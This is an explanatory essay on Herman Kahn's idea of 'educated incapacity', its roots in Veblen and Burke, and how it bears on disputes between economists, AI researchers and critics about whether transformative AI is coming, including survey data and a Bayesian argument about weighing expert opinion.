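# Herman Kahn's "educated incapacity" and expert blind spots about advanced AI

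## What Kahn meant by educated incapacity

Educated incapacity is a learned inability to see problems or solutions outside the framework a person was taught to think in. The phrase comes from Herman Kahn (1922–1983), an American nuclear strategist and futurist, who adapted it from "trained incapacity", a term the economist Thorstein Veblen coined in 1914. According to the biography in Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn started as a physicist and mathematician at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s, became famous with the book *On Thermonuclear War*, and left RAND in 1961 to found the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation.

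People now make similar arguments about advanced AI, mostly without Kahn's wording. Some writers argue that training keeps specialists from taking transformative AI seriously, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Others make the same charge against the people who expect it. Both camps also argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Transformative AI and AGI might not arrive together. A system could transform the economy while still being bad at some kinds of thinking, and an AGI that was very expensive to run might change little at first.

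### The expert and the amateur

Kahn set out the idea in five paragraphs in *The Expert and Educated Incapacity*. Hudson Institute republishes the piece without a date. It most likely comes from *World Economic Development: 1979 and Beyond* (1979), where Kahn included a "personal note" headed "Educated Incapacity".

Kahn defined educated incapacity as an "acquired or learned inability to understand or even perceive a problem", let alone solve it. The failure comes before any weighing of evidence. Someone who considers a possibility and judges it unlikely may be mistaken, but does not have an educated incapacity, because they did see the possibility. Kahn did not object to training itself. Society wants skills that people can get only through training, and that training also narrows their perspective.

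He then made the stronger claim that the more expert, or at least the more educated, people are, the less likely they are to see a solution outside the framework they learned. An amateur who never learned the accepted framework will often be more likely than an expert to see a possibility it rules out. Kahn was writing only about these excluded possibilities, and nothing in his argument suggests that amateurs do better on ordinary questions.

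Kahn's one illustration is medicine. He wrote that anyone sensible takes a health problem to a trained doctor before an untrained person, but that the medical profession is often the last to accept a cure that conflicts with accepted concepts. He named no cure or episode, and the example is weak evidence. A doctor who rejects a new cure has perceived it, so slowness to accept it is not quite the inability in the definition. Presumably most treatments that contradict established medicine are also useless, so a profession that resisted all of them would be last to accept the few good ones but still be right far more often than an amateur who accepted everything. To show that training had made doctors' judgment worse, Kahn would have had to count the bad cures they kept out as well as the good ones they delayed.

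### The universities and the New Class

Kahn thought the problem was old and common to all professions, but worse under modern conditions, and his explanation was political. He argued that large organisations create many specialisms and fill them with people from a narrow range of social and cultural backgrounds. Their bureaucracies depend on the "New Class", a term of the period for university-educated professionals who work with ideas and administration, or at least on graduates of universities that teach liberal and progressive viewpoints "almost to the exclusion of hard or tough perspectives". He was also suspicious of business schools, and guessed that the more prestigious the school and the harder the course, the more likely its graduates were to be ideologues and narrow technicians with little feel for real decisions.

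Kahn also used the term for a blind spot with a different cause from the doctors' one. In the United States of his day, he wrote, educated incapacity seemed to come from the general intellectual milieu "rather than from a specific education". He found that milieu in its clearest form at leading universities, above all in departments of psychology, sociology and history. He thought people raised in it had trouble with fairly simple "reality testing" about the attitudes of the lower middle classes, national security, national prestige, welfare and race. A physicist would not share a blind spot that doctors get from medical concepts, but one that came from campus opinion would affect doctors, physicists and historians alike, and would have little to do with how much training they had in their own disciplines.

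The political use of the term appeared several years earlier. In *Hudson Standard World #1*, Kahn and Martel (1974) projected political and economic trends for corporate clients over the decade to 1985, and listed educated incapacity as a growing worldwide problem. They described it as "illusioned, irrelevant, ideological or other impractical argumentation among intellectual elites", accompanied by more emphasis on feeling and emotion. They feared that a society with less and less reality testing would adopt increasingly wild policies until it could no longer deal with its problems. They suggested that this, rather than safety and affluence, might limit growth.

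Under the next heading, they gave what may be a better example than the doctors, though without using the term. A colleague had noticed that economists trained at Harvard, Yale and Columbia who worked in poor countries framed problems in ways that might suit the United States. They worried about the just distribution of income when, in Kahn and Martel's view, the pressing need was production and investment. In this example, it is clear which framework supposedly blinds the experts and what it keeps them from seeing. But it is only one colleague's observation, and economists disagree about whether a poor country should put investment before distribution.

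Kahn's definition had nearly reached its final wording by 1976, in *The Next Two Hundred Years*, which he wrote with William Brown and Leon Martel. A reader's review on the book's ThriftBooks page quotes the definition from page 22, where Kahn tied the problem to a society in which knowledge counts for more than experience. The reviewer advises others to remember the passage the next time someone with a PhD lectures them on global warming, which shows how people can use the idea to dismiss experts without saying what they got wrong.

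Kahn offered his judgment as a well-placed observer but no data, and he qualified the part about business schools with "I would guess". He could have asked graduates and non-graduates factual questions about, say, what lower-middle-class voters believed, and compared their errors. He also had a stake in the argument. Hudson Institute was then fighting the view, held by many academics, that resources and pollution would soon halt economic growth. In a funding proposal of October 1974, filed together with Kahn and Martel's memorandum, the institute aimed to move public debate "from resigned pessimism to reasoned optimism" and declared that by 1977 most intellectuals throughout the world should share its outlook. Recognizing other people's incapacity did not guarantee good forecasts, either. The 1974 memorandum projected that world output would grow by perhaps six percent a year in 1975–1985,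 barring a depression or long recession, but actual growth was closer to three percent.

Kahn conceded that other groups might be "equally biased and illusioned", only in more traditional ways, and that all cultures have deep educated incapacities. If he was right, a fair use of the term has to allow that critics of the universities have them too.

### What Veblen and Burke had said

The phrase has a more complicated history than Kahn suggested. In 2003 the sociologist Robert Stallings reported that he had searched Veblen's published works for "trained incapacity" without finding it, and challenged anyone else to do so. Wais, in *Trained Incapacity*, located it in *The Instinct of Workmanship and the Industrial Arts* (1914), in a passage on why the parties to modern industry work at cross purposes. Veblen thought business people run industry only for money and treat the effects on production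 and the community as incidental. He blamed part of the trouble on their trained incapacity to appreciate what the industrial system as a whole requires.

Veblen based this idea on a theory of habit he had published in 1898, which held that people find it easy to think about what they regularly do and come to regard whatever fits their routine as right and good. The blindness should therefore deepen with exposure. In 1914 Veblen wrote that a "trained inability" to see anything but the money side of a transaction affects owners more than their workmen, and those who deal only in finance most of all. Kahn's phrase "the more expert" likewise implies that the blindness grows with expertise. In 1918 Veblen complained that business schools widened a student's "field of ignorance" while making the student more effective within the specialty, though he did not repeat the phrase there.

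Kahn, however, wrote that Veblen had used the phrase, "among other things", for people whose training in engineering or sociology left them unable to understand issues they would otherwise have understood, but he cited no passage. The use that Wais located concerns business, and so does the later discussion of business schools. The difference matters beyond historical accuracy because the two men had different mechanisms in mind. Veblen's business people have learned to pursue a purpose and notice whatever serves it, while Kahn's experts have learned a set of concepts and miss what those concepts leave out. A large enough bonus might get the business people to attend to the community's welfare, but it would not give an expert a missing concept.

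The literary theorist Kenneth Burke broadened the phrase "trained incapacity", holding that the concept "properly applies to all men", not only to business people. He defined it as the state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses". His example is a flock of chickens trained to come for food when a bell rings. When the same bell calls them to punishment, they still come, because they learned their lesson well. In *Permanence and Change* (1935), Burke credited the phrase to Veblen, though he later could not remember where he had read it, and in a 1983 interview he wondered whether it had come from the essayist Randolph Bourne. He also believed that experiments could verify the concept, and psychologists have since run experiments on inflexible experts.

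Burke valued the concept because it made certain accusations unnecessary. Past training explains why the chickens run to their punishment, so he saw no need to conclude that they refuse to face reality or that some escape mechanism is at work.

### Inability, disregard and refusal

Burke's point about the chickens separates two things that arguments about blind experts often confuse. Veblen had already drawn another distinction, between inability and disregard. Immediately after coining his phrase, he added that the cross purposes in industry were perhaps not even chiefly due to inability, and he put more weight on a "habitual, and conventionally righteous disregard of other than pecuniary considerations". Wais treats the two as closely linked, since a fixed attention to money produces both. They may arise that way, but the distinction still matters because someone who disregards a matter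 could understand it perfectly well and have been taught, or be paid, to think it isn't their concern.

Kahn did not carefully distinguish disregard from incapacity. *Ways To Go Wrong*, Kahn and Wiener's list of ten pitfalls in social decisions, begins with the use of criteria that are too narrow. They wrote that some decision-makers do this because of self-interest, partisanship or a parochial outlook, and others because they have no practice in weighing criteria that have only recently begun to matter. Self-interest is a reason to disregard a criterion, while being unaccustomed to it is much closer to incapacity, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

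Refusing to think about a subject is different from educated incapacity, and Kahn wrote about it long before he wrote about educated incapacity. *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962) opens with the trade in girls forced into prostitution in Victorian England. Kahn argued that it lasted years longer there than on the Continent, partly because respectable people could not discuss it openly. His next example was patients who avoid treatment because cancer is too horrible to think about. He then turned to his own 1960 book on how a thermonuclear war might start, how to make one less likely, and how to cope with the consequences. Some reviewers disputed his strategy or his methods. Many others objected that nobody should have written such a book at all, and Kahn compared them to kings who punished the messenger for bad news.

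Kahn allowed that looking away is often healthy, since everyone will die and few people would live better for dwelling on it. But he argued that "when our reluctance to consider danger brings danger nearer, repression has gone too far". Such repression involves no lack of understanding. Kahn's critics understood what a nuclear war would be, and they wanted the discussion stopped because the prospect horrified them.

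Experts and laypeople have nearly opposite roles in the two essays. In the 1962 essay, the professional analyst examines an ugly subject with detachment while outsiders flinch. In the later one, amateurs see what professionals miss. Kahn could consistently hold both views, since detachment and narrowness may well come from the same training. He also wanted the public in the nuclear debate, partly because people outside official channels might contribute ideas that insiders lacked. He was not a general critic of expertise, though a reader who knows only the later text could take him for one.

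The three explanations can be distinguished by how people behave. Consider an AI researcher who dismisses the prospect of transformative AI. A researcher who is unable to understand the argument for it will probably fail to restate that argument in a form its supporters would accept, and a better explanation or time in another field might help. A researcher who merely disregards the prospect can restate the argument accurately but will add that it has no bearing on the work at hand. This attitude would probably shift if funding or promotion depended on it. A researcher who refuses to consider the prospect will object to the conversation itself, for example by calling it alarmist or in bad taste.

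The researcher may also have understood the argument and judged it weak. Burke used the term "terministic screen" for the selective view of the world that comes with a specialised language. Tom Wright, an English teacher who commented on Wais's essay, warned against assuming that people suffer from trained incapacity because their screen differs from one's own. He pointed out that a biologist and a student of rhetoric will describe the gap between humans and apes quite differently, and that neither description is evidence that its author is blind to anything.

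## The case that training keeps specialists from seeing transformative AI

No notable author seems to have applied Kahn's phrase to AI, but critics often make similar arguments about economists. Economics is a good test case because economists have settled ideas about the things AGI would change, such as work, machines, prices and growth.

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in detail that economics courses teach concepts that are useful for most purposes but make people worse at thinking about AGI. He defined AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running companies, doing research and learning new skills. He agreed that no such system existed yet, but he took human brains as proof that one is possible and expected to see it in his lifetime.

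### What economics courses teach

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, such as machines and buildings. AGI is not a person, so economists will tend to classify it as capital. Byrnes thought both terms carry unstated assumptions that would not hold for AGI. People have to find uses for capital, but workers can look for a job, learn a different one or start a firm, and AGI as he defined it could do all of that too. The classification affects forecasts. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, partly because people had to reorganise the factories around them. A similar delay seems likely if AGI is one more machine, but if it behaves more like a large number of skilled new workers, it could do much of the reorganising itself.

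Courses also teach students to expect a market to settle at a price where supply equals demand. Byrnes argued that the market for AGI would not settle, because AGI combines a property of labour markets with a property of product markets. In labour markets, extra workers need not make work less valuable in the long run, because when a population grows, there are also more things worth doing. Economists call the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour" fallacy. Manufactured products follow experience curves, which means each unit gets cheaper as an industry makes more of them.

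Let v(N) be what one more AGI can earn when N already exist, and c(N) what it costs to build and run. For an ordinary product, v falls as N rises, and expansion stops when v equals c. On Byrnes's assumptions, c falls but v does not, so once v exceeds c, it stays higher. Each AGI then pays for more AGIs, which can do the building themselves, and their number grows exponentially. Byrnes pointed out that humanity has already grown this way, from a few thousand individuals to eight billion, and that a cyanobacterium can copy itself in a day using sunlight and common materials.

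Both assumptions could fail. A shortage of chips or electricity could push c back up. An economist could also answer that a market can be in equilibrium at every moment while prices and quantities change enormously from year to year. Byrnes expected shortages to be brief because firms redesign products around scarce parts, and because human-level computing needs no rare materials, since brains use none. The remaining disagreement is about how long bottlenecks last. Economists discuss such questions routinely, so the idea of equilibrium seems unlikely to blind them to this one.

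Economists often treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing, but Byrnes thought the world could change beyond recognition without GDP growing especially fast. A new technology might be so cheap that it adds little to total spending, while regulation keeps other sectors expensive. People debating growth rates could then miss most of what AGI does.

Byrnes considered the teaching about trade the most important of the four. Introductory courses show that trading is better than isolation, but the stronger side can sometimes do better still by killing the other party and taking what it has. People who know the history of colonialism, or have only seen films about robots, will ask what the AGIs want, who has the military power, and whether friendly systems will stay friendly as they get stronger. Byrnes thought economics students learn to stop asking these questions because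 they think of AGI as capital, like an injection-moulding machine, whose motives nobody worries about. His criticism may be fair to introductory courses, but he also aimed it at prominent professors, and economists do study war, theft and property rights.

### The rule and the exception

The four arguments lead to a claim about how economists reason. Economists work from the rule that certain things never happen in real economies, but AGI would make some of those things happen, so the rule cannot hold if AGI is possible. Byrnes thought that AGI is possible and the rule is therefore wrong, but that many economists are so used to the rule that they treat the conflict as a refutation of AGI.

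The conflict alone does not show which statement to give up. Byrnes has a good reason to give up the rule, since it summarises economies in which people did nearly all the thinking and so is weak evidence about an economy in which they don't. But even if AGI is possible, it may not be near, so an economist who applies the rule only to the next ten years might be right.

Byrnes was criticising economists who do not take in the idea of AGI at all. They hear it as nonsense, or assume the speaker means a better version of today's software and reply to that. This is close to what Kahn meant by educated incapacity. Byrnes had little quarrel with economists who accept that AGI would have extreme consequences but do not expect it soon, as long as they admit they are siding with some AI experts against others.

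One of Byrnes's examples was Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Byrnes complained that Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of AI's effects assumed, without discussion, that nobody would develop methods far beyond current language models. He allowed that the assumption might be correct, but wanted it stated at the start. A blind spot would explain the omission, but so would a deliberate choice to model only existing technology. Byrnes relied on conversations and published remarks. To show that economics courses caused the problem, he would have needed to compare economists with similar people who had studied something else.

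### Other professions

Byrnes did not think economists were unusually at fault. He argued that computer scientists who work on language models tend to imagine AGI as a 2025 language model, and that soldiers tend to imagine it as another weapon. If he is right, each profession should make a different kind of mistake, so if they all conclude that little will change, the content of their training is probably not the reason.

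In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, the technology investor and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) called AI founders naive about the benefits of their technology and accused economists of a different sort of "tunnel vision". In his view, economists see smooth, self-adjusting markets everywhere, predict gradual gains in productivity and dismiss extreme scenarios, whether good or bad. The phrase is close to Kahn's "educated incapacity", but much of Ferguson's evidence concerns self-interest. He recalled prominent economists who defended financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis, and noted that companies were paying many leading economists. He cited no economist's forecast about AI. He also disclosed investments in Nvidia, Microsoft, six AI venture funds and many start-ups, so he stands to gain if economists are underestimating the technology.

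Ferguson rated psychology, sociology and military studies above economics because he thought they put reality before models. But Byrnes counted soldiers among those with a blind spot, and Kahn thought the problem was worst in departments of psychology, sociology and history. These critics disagree about which specialists are blind, and each may be judging partly by who disagrees with him.

In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson maintained that human-level AI might be thousands of years away for all he knew. In *On being wrong about AI*, he attributed this mistake to demanding proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay the same. He did not blame his training, and people without specialist training can make the same mistake.

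Another of Aaronson's memories fits Kahn's argument better. In 2014 he thought that somebody could build a vastly better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this, and supposed they had a good reason he didn't know. Aaronson, who worked in a neighbouring field, had roughly the right idea but dropped it out of respect for the specialists.

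Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented on Aaronson's essay that researchers in 2010 believed they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory "suggested that such progress should have been impossible" in the foreseeable future. In this case, specialist theory did rule out something that then happened. But if Belkin considered the possibility at the time and rejected it on theoretical grounds, he was able to see it but misjudged it. He also doubted that anyone could have foreseen the progress from the methods then available.

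### The economists' reply

Economists can answer that they understand AGI but doubt that it is coming soon. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded in 2025 that they share most of their economic reasoning with people who expect explosive growth, but disagree with them about what AI will be able to do. The disagreement, he wrote, "is about the AI, not about the economics". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage to dispute it.

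Acemoglu's position seems to fit the reply, since he has evidently considered AGI. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that the large gains others forecast would in effect require AGI.

Other economists have put something like AGI into their models. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research, so that growth keeps accelerating. They also cite a model by Korinek in which productivity after AGI could grow by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. The ordinary tools of growth theory can therefore describe explosive growth, though many economists may never think to use them that way.

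### What economists forecast when they assume rapid progress

If Cunningham was right, economists who assume for the sake of argument that AI becomes extremely capable should forecast extreme results. Karger and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and February 2026 by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers.

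Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also made conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under a given scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. This is close to AGI as Byrnes defined it.

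| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Median annual growth by 2050 if progress is rapid | Middle half of those growth forecasts | Median share of adults in the labour force in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 16% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 55% |
| Public | 18% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% | 58% |

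The economists' answers count against the claim that they disagree only about capabilities. They forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year without assuming any scenario, and assuming rapid progress raised that by only one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario made up 16.1 percent of the total, compared with 0.3 percent for disagreement about which scenario would occur. Nearly all the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty.

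Part of the disagreement within a scenario may still have been about AI, because one person could imagine a system that barely qualifies as rapid progress and another a system far beyond that. Karger and colleagues thought this had a limited effect. They also acknowledged that the survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards it.

The economists' reasons give Byrnes some support. The economists most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers, which is a natural comparison for someone who thinks of AI as capital. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that a number of economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none had done so before. That is very close to the inference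 Byrnes criticised. But one economist wrote that humanity might lose control of AI systems and that most of civilisation could perish, which is the sort of danger Byrnes thought an economics education teaches people to ignore.

The other groups' answers make it hard to attribute the low forecasts entirely to training in economics. When they assumed no particular scenario, AI company employees and economists had the same median forecast of 2.5 percent growth by 2030. Under rapid AI progress, the median forecast was 5.3 percent a year among AI experts and 3.5 percent among economists, rates at which an economy doubles in about 13 and 20 years. The difference was largest among the most optimistic respondents. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10 percent or more, while three quarters of the economists forecast 4.5 percent or less. But the median AI expert's forecast was still far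 below the 30 percent growth that some writers on explosive growth discuss, and many of these experts presumably never trained as economists.

Economics training might explain why so few economists made very high forecasts. Career choice might also explain this, since people who expect AI to change everything have more reason to work on AI. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Its conditional forecasts also combine company staff with policy researchers, so they do not show how much company staff alone differ from economists.

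Byrnes's own point about GDP is another reason for caution, because a low growth forecast doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster expects little to change. On employment, economists were about as ready as AI experts to expect a large fall in the share of adults working or looking for work. The public, whom Byrnes would expect to see more clearly, forecast the smallest fall.

A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and the median computer scientist 15 percent. Assuming rapid progress, the computer scientists expected growth of 5.5 percent by 2050 and the economists 4.0 percent. These economists were at least as willing as the computer scientists to believe in very capable AI, but expected it to affect the economy less.

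Both panels probably overstate how seriously the profession takes transformative AI. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for the main survey, and only 147 finished it, before exclusions. Nearly all the economists in the final sample worked on AI, growth or technological change. Experts who consider AGI an incoherent idea are unlikely to complete an eight-hour survey about it.

### "We Must Act Now"

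In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on the economics of transformative AI. They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Lichtenberg, *'We are driving in the fog'*, 2026). Korinek and Cunningham were among the four organisers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026), and the signatories included Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

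The signatories chose themselves, and some are not economists, so the list cannot show how common the view is in the profession. They also committed only to what AI "may" do. But someone who could not conceive of transformative AI would have no reason to sign even that.

The statement was nothing new for some signatories. Korinek, for example, had been modelling such a transformation for years. Acemoglu is better evidence that economists can change their minds. Lichtenberg describes him as the field's most rigorous sceptic about AI and productivity, and reports that recent advances have made him more worried about disruption in the near term. He can still hold his earlier view that a boom would require AGI while taking more seriously the chance that something like AGI will arrive.

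## The same charge against those who expect transformative AI, and what it can prove

Kahn admitted that all cultures have deep educated incapacities, and the training of people who expect transformative AI may have given them some too. Machine-learning researchers learn to turn a problem into a task with a score, and then to raise the score. Once a program works, they can run it on thousands of computers the next day. They can have long careers without ever getting a drug past a regulator, persuading a hospital to change its routines or waiting years for a power line. Many writers on AI safety are even further from such work, because they have spent years reasoning about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would do once it existed. AI specialists may therefore wrongly expect hospitals, ministries and armies to change as fast as software does, just as economists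 may wrongly picture AGI as one more machine.

Parts of this charge appear in three recent essays, though only one of them comes close to blaming training.

### Three critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sorted people by whether they take seriously how much AI could change and whether they take seriously the obstacles that would slow the change down. They gave the name "technological determinism" to the view that superintelligence will transform society by sweeping the obstacles away. They attributed this view to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics.

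Their example is medicine. Many determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. An opponent might answer that clinical trials take years, however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but think people on both sides neglect to ask whether drug testing could itself become faster.

They dispute the determinists' conclusion but don't trace it to anyone's education. Their remarks on measurement are closer to describing something specialists learn. Most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to check, and they agree that AI has progressed rapidly on those tasks. But they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work, and in their first trials expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. A researcher trained to treat scores as a measure of ability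 could well miss such a gap, which would be an educated incapacity in Kahn's sense.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero. He defined AGI demandingly, as a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area of thought. He argued that people who expect AGI misunderstand intelligence, organisation, politics and war, which social scientists and philosophers have debated for decades or longer. In war, for example, machines can observe and shoot, but he thinks people must still supply the goals and values behind a decision.

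Lindsay blamed "Arrogance, Grift, and Ignorance", whose initials spell AGI. Of the three, ignorance is closest to Kahn's idea, but Lindsay meant that technologists lack an education in politics, whereas Kahn meant a blindness that education produces. Reading political science could remedy the ignorance Lindsay described, but an engineer with an educated incapacity would read it and still not see the point.

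The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, comes closest to blaming training. He wrote about the rationalists, an online and Californian community devoted to better reasoning, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky is a leading figure. Newport said they spent years studying what would happen *if* a dangerous superintelligence existed, then began to ask what would happen *when* it did after ChatGPT appeared. He thought they had obsessed over the hypothetical for so long that they could not help believing events had proved them right. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anyone will clone one.

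Another explanation fits Newport's history just as well. People who had thought about superintelligence for years may have changed their minds because they saw ChatGPT as evidence that it was closer. Newport qualified his account with "as best I can tell". As part of his case against them, he also wrote that the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything beyond basic demonstrations, which is no longer true.

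Byrnes answered Newport in the comments. He agreed that language models would not lead to superintelligence, but thought that nobody could confidently rule out superintelligence within 20 years, and that people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement or the climate. He also disagreed with Newport about a remark by Yudkowsky on "Johnny-come-lately kids", which Newport took as contempt for anyone who was not an early believer. Byrnes thought Yudkowsky meant people who have only ever known language models and who conclude that if those cannot become superintelligent, nothing can. If Byrnes is right, Yudkowsky was himself accusing newcomers of something like educated incapacity.

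### The AI Futures Project's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the argument about obstacles in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. A few months later, the AI Futures Project published a long reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's forecasters also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

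Narayanan and Kapoor relied partly on their earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still used decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought safety concerns were a major reason. For example, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

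The forecasters replied that this evidence came from the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones would set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. They cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. They called the focus on prediction tools "a relic of the 2010s AI debate", which comes close to saying that Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier research had misled them. They also argued that their scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models.

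The two sides also disagreed about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to self-driving cars, which took over two decades because developers could not safely rush the testing. The forecasters answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and future delays may be shorter. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may be drawing on abilities that evolution gave them, which AI would have to get some other way.

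The reply is more convincing about chatbots than about institutions. The surveys count anyone who uses AI, however little, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that the 40 percent of American adults who used generative AI in August 2024 did so for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The forecasters doubted that hours measure importance, which is reasonable, since one piece of advice can change a policy. But a drug company cannot quietly bypass a regulator as a doctor can bypass a hospital's purchasing department. For obstacles like that, the forecasters relied on superintelligence itself, which they expected to help by, for instance, influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues object to this step. It may be wrong, but it shows that the forecasters had noticed the bureaucracies.

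By November 2025 the two groups understood each other well enough to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together, revising it until everyone was satisfied that it represented their views. The forecasters accepted that AI would spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrived, by which both groups meant AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the most capable people. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their own view would have failed if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They didn't expect that to happen, because they thought building it would require slow feedback from the real world. In a guide to their essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they headed one section "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". Both groups seem to have understood the other's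 worldview anyway, so an inability to perceive the other side's argument is a poor explanation of why they still disagree.

### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had stopped refuting their opponents and now only explained why they held their views. He coined the name Bulverism for explaining how an opponent came to be wrong without first showing that he is wrong. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, is five years old when he hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that his father says so because he is a man. The father is right, and he would still be right even if she had correctly explained why he believed it.

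Lewis used a bank balance as an illustration. Suppose a man calculates that he has a large sum in his account, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to check the figures, because studying the man's psychology can't show what the balance is. If the figures are wrong, it may then be interesting to ask whether the man's wishes caused the mistake. In a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), David Llewellyn Dodds quotes Lewis's remark that Bulverists try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", and that they themselves have reasons and not causes.

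Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. An accurate account of a belief's origin can still leave open whether the belief is true. Likewise, an economist who shows that a critic's argument is Bulverism has not shown that growth will stay low, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Unlike Bulver's mother, Byrnes gave reasons for thinking the economists' assumptions would fail before he explained why economists hold them. He was less sure of the explanation. When a commenter pointed out that plenty of people outside economics also dismiss AGI, Byrnes still thought economics training contributed in at least some cases. But he granted that he might be "just mistaken about where those people are coming from", and added that arguing about Bulverism was probably not worth much effort. His arguments about labour,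 markets, GDP and trade do not depend on whether that explanation is right.

### How much an expert's opinion should count

A bank balance is unlike transformative AI in one way that matters here. The friend can check the figures today, but nobody can yet check what AI will do to the economy by 2050. Most people have to rely partly on experts, and it is then reasonable to ask how those experts came by their opinions. If training makes them dismiss a scenario whether or not it is true, their dismissal deserves less weight. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much less:

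P(true, given dismissal) = P(true) × P(dismissal if true) ÷ [P(true) × P(dismissal if true) + P(false) × P(dismissal if false)]

Suppose a scenario has a 20 percent probability before experts judge it, and experts dismiss 95 percent of false scenarios. Out of 100 scenarios like it, 20 are true and 80 are false, and the experts dismiss 76 of the false ones. If they can usually recognise a true scenario, they might dismiss only 30 percent of the true ones, or 6. Then 6 of the 82 scenarios they dismiss are true, so their dismissal lowers the probability from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If training blinds them and they dismiss 90 percent of the true scenarios, or 18, then 18 of the 94 they dismiss are true, and the probability falls only to about 19 percent.

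The same calculation applies to believers who endorse the scenario 95 percent of the time when it is true. The strength of their endorsement as evidence depends on how often they would also endorse it when it is false.

| Opinion | How often they give it if the scenario is true | How often they give it if it is false | Probability afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal by experts who can usually see a true scenario | 30% | 95% | 7% |
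| Dismissal by blinded experts | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Endorsement by believers who usually reject a false scenario | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| Endorsement by believers who accept almost anything | 95% | 90% | 21% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. If experts are blind to a scenario, their dismissal of it is nearly worthless as evidence, so the probability returns almost to where it started. The dismissal would support the scenario only if experts dismissed true scenarios more often than false ones, which a critic would need to show separately. Persuading an audience that economists are blind to AGI therefore removes a reason to doubt AGI without adding any reason to expect it. Likewise, showing that rationalists would have believed in superintelligence anyway removes their belief as a reason to expect it, but is not evidence against it.

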